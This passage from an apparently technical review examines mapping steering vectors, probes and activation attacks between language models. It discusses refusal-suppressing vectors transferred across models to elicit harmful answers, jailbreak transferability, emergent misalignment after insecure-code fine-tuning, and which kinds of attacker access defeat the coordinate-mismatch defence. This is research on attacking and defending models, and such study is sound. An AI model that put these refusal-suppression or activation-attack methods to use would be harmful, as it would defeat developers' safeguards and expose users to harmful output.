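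For Llama 3, the vectors targeted seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to choose an answer that showed the behaviour. In most cases the mapped vector had a similar effect to the model's own vector. For GPT-2, they subtracted toxicity vectors while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text, and the mapped and original vectors again had similar effects in most cases. Their charts compare mapped vectors with the model's own vectors and with no steering, but not with random vectors. The missing comparison matters more for GPT-2, because a vector that merely garbles the text could also make it less toxic.

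The success is a little surprising given the two conversion rules, because output embeddings are readout vectors, which convert like gradients, while steering vectors are perturbations. A map fitted to output embeddings should work on steering vectors only if it is close to a rotation with an overall scaling, at least along the directions of the steering vectors. The result is therefore some indirect evidence that there is little uneven stretching between these models in those directions.

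Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, included the missing control, and the mapped vectors failed it. Syed fine-tuned four models from different families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral, with 1 to 3 billion parameters) on insecure code, after which the models often put code into answers where it didn't belong. For each model, Syed computed a direction, the average final-layer activation after fine-tuning minus the average before, and subtracted it while the model ran. To carry directions between models, Syed fitted linear maps by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.

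Syed counted how many of 115 answers contained stray code. Syed compared each direction with random and perpendicular ones of the same length, and with a direction from the wrong layer or model. A direction passed only if every control reduced the count by less than half as much.

| Direction subtracted | Fall in answers with stray code | Result of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 21 to 51 | Three of four models passed, and Gemma was borderline |
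| Mapped from another model, 6 of 12 pairs | 13 to 46 | All six failed at least one control |
| Mapped from another model, other 6 pairs | 0 or 1 | Too little effect to test |

The direction mapped from Qwen to Llama cut Llama's count from 79 to 33, and Llama's own direction cut it from 83 to 32. But random and perpendicular control directions reduced the count by at least half as much as the mapped one, so the similar drops don't show that the mapping recovered almost all of the effect.

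Syed suggests that the models are sensitive to perturbation near the relevant direction. Another possible explanation is that the mapped direction was much longer than Llama's own. This is probably true, since random directions as long as the mapped one affected Llama a lot, while random directions as long as Llama's own did almost nothing. The maps may also have been poor. The fit used 115 prompts, so it can have determined a couple of hundred directions at most, and this Llama model's activation vectors have 2,048 dimensions.

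In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) questioned a different assumption, that each layer has a single counterpart in the other model. They used about a thousand conversations to train maps for 42 ordered pairs of models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each map rebuilds a layer of one model from a weighted mix of the other's layers, with weights that depend on the input. On new prompts, the nearest real activation to a mapped one came from the same prompt 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 69% to 76% for the best methods that paired each layer with just one other. Restricting the trained map to one layer at a time also made it worse.

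Sudakov and colleagues then used the maps to suppress refusals, the closest of the three tests to an attack. For each prompt, they mapped model B's activations into model A's space, added a vector that stops A from refusing harmful requests, and mapped the resulting change back into B. On three sets of harmful requests, this produced more harmful answers than the other maps they tried, by a wide margin.

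Part of their map is nonlinear, so no single matrix can convert perturbations from model A to model B. The same vector in A becomes a different change in B for each prompt. A universal attack would lose one of its advantages, because the attacker would have to read B's activations on every new input to know what to add.

| Test | Networks | What was carried | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* | Language and vision-language models | Image jailbreaks and attacks on activations | Yes |
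| Lee and colleagues | Different sizes within a family | Steering vectors | No |
| Syed | Four different families | Directions linked to stray code | No |
| Sudakov and colleagues | Seven models from three families | Refusal-suppressing vectors | In purpose, but not optimised |

None of the three tests with fitted maps compares networks that differ only in seed. Such networks should be easier to map onto each other, since they share their architecture and data, but McCann reports no test of rotated steering vectors on Pythia.

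### What a good fit can miss

Researchers usually judge a map by how well it reconstructs ordinary activations. The fit captures little or nothing about directions that rarely appear in those activations, as in the bracket-matching model, but an attacker can still exploit those directions.

Suppose a layer has 512 activations, 50 directions account for 99% of their variance, and a fitted rotation is perfect along those 50 directions but random along the other 462. The rotation still explains about 98% of the variance. Let s be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the 50 well-fitted directions. After mapping, the best L2 attack on the source has an average transfer ratio of s, because the rotation sends the rest of the attack in random directions. If the gradient is spread evenly over all 512 directions, s is 50/512, and the mapped attack keeps only about a tenth of its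 harm.

This depends on whether later layers respond to the directions that ordinary activations leave unused. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) comes closest to testing this on siblings. Truong and Phan trained five networks, each with five hidden layers of 512 units, from different seeds to recognise handwritten digits. They continued training until neural collapse, when the last hidden layer gives nearly the same activations for every image of a class. They then computed Procrustes fits between the networks' last hidden layers.

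In the three networks Truong and Phan examined for this, the activations occupied only 45 to 50 of the 512 directions, so the data left the rotation undetermined in more than 460. When they replaced the undetermined part with random alternatives, the scores on new images didn't change. That would happen if the new images produced no activation in those directions, but Truong and Phan also found that the readout had almost no weight there (at most 0.2% by their measure). A perturbation in those directions would therefore do very little harm to the source network, so an attacker loses almost nothing by mapping it badly.

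This is reassuring for the last layer of these networks, but it may not hold for other networks or for earlier layers. These networks were trained with weight decay for hundreds of epochs, which tends to remove readout weights that serve no purpose. Networks with less training or no weight decay could keep random sensitivities from their initial weights. Earlier layers feed into nonlinear layers, where a large attack can trigger responses that ordinary images never do.

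In the same experiment, Truong and Phan found errors even where the fit was well determined. When they converted one network's readout and applied it to another network's activations, the scores were off by 12% to 19%, depending on the pair. Fitting on different samples of images barely changed these errors. The errors could also be used to identify which network a readout had come from in all 20 ordered pairs. So sibling networks keep differences that no rotation removes, even on an easy task and after their activations have collapsed to a very simple shape.

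Truong and Phan didn't try an attack, and a 13% error in ordinary scores doesn't mean that a mapped attack would keep 87% of its harm. A direct test would require optimising an activation attack on one sibling, mapping it to another, and measuring the damage there, which none of these experiments did.

### Mismatched coordinates as a defence

The abstract of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* describes misaligned internal interfaces as a "natural defense" against transfer attacks. How much protection they give depends on what the attacker can do to the target:

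| Attacker's access to the target | Protection from mismatched coordinates |
|---|---|
| Can write activations, but can't read them or see the scores | Strong |
| Can write activations and see the scores | Weak, because repeated trials reveal the gradient |
| Can write activations and read them for known inputs | Uncertain, because the attacker can fit a map |
| Has the weights | None, because the attacker can compute the gradient |

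The attack in the second row needs no source network. Adding 0.1 to either of the rotated twin's activations lowers the score by 0.1, so an attacker can learn from two trials that the readout is (−1, −1) and work out the best attack. A layer of 512 units takes about 512 trials per input, which is slow but not difficult if attempts are unlimited.

Fitting a map requires paired activations from the target, and an attacker who can collect those often has the weights too and can attack directly. Collaborative inference, where a device runs the early layers and a server runs the rest, is a realistic exception. An attacker who controls the device can read its activations for any image but can't see the server's layers. They could fit a map from their own sibling network. They could also train new later layers on the device's activations and attack those, which requires no map. The new layers would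 use the same coordinates as the server's layers but might not have the same weaknesses.

So the protection is greatest against someone who can tamper with activations, for example in transit, but can't interpret them or see the result. It disappears between copies of the same network and is weak between fine-tuned versions of one model. Many deployed models are such copies or versions.

The abstract's main example is different because an attacker on a vision-language model changes only pixels. A mismatch between the models' projectors can stop an image jailbreak built on another model, but it doesn't stop text jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 text jailbreaks on 20 models with downloadable weights and found more transfer between models that represented harmless prompts similarly. Training one model to imitate another on harmless prompts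 alone increased both the similarity and the transfer. An attacker may therefore be able to make a better source model without sending the target a suspicious request. This should help input attacks more than activation attacks, since a model can imitate another's answers without copying the axes of its activation space.

Gupta and colleagues also consider the idea that models' representations converge as the models grow, so one activation attack might eventually work on many of them. That would require the models to share coordinate axes as well as geometry. If only the geometry converged, maps fitted between the models would become more accurate, which would help only attackers who can fit such a map.

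Defenders face the same mismatch. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect something like a false answer. Both probes and steering vectors that make a model safer depend on the coordinates of the network they were developed on, so a developer who retrains from a new seed can't expect either to work unchanged.

Mapping between networks has given mixed results so far, at least when the networks are different models. Sudakov and colleagues mapped hallucination-detecting probes from one model to another, and the probes scored 0.66 to 0.69, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In Syed's experiment, each model's own direction distinguished its activations before fine-tuning from those after with 99.6% accuracy. Mapped directions were 72% to 93% accurate in 11 of the 12 model pairs, though the figures for maps into Gemma were very uncertain. Syed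 concludes that mapped directions are useful for screening unfamiliar models but not for correcting them.

A model's developer can handle the mismatch between two networks' coordinates more easily than most attackers can. Developers have the weights and can collect as many paired activations as they want. They can also usually retrain a probe or rebuild a steering vector on the new network instead of mapping the old one, so the mismatch mostly means extra work for them. An attacker who can't read the target's activations can't fit a map.
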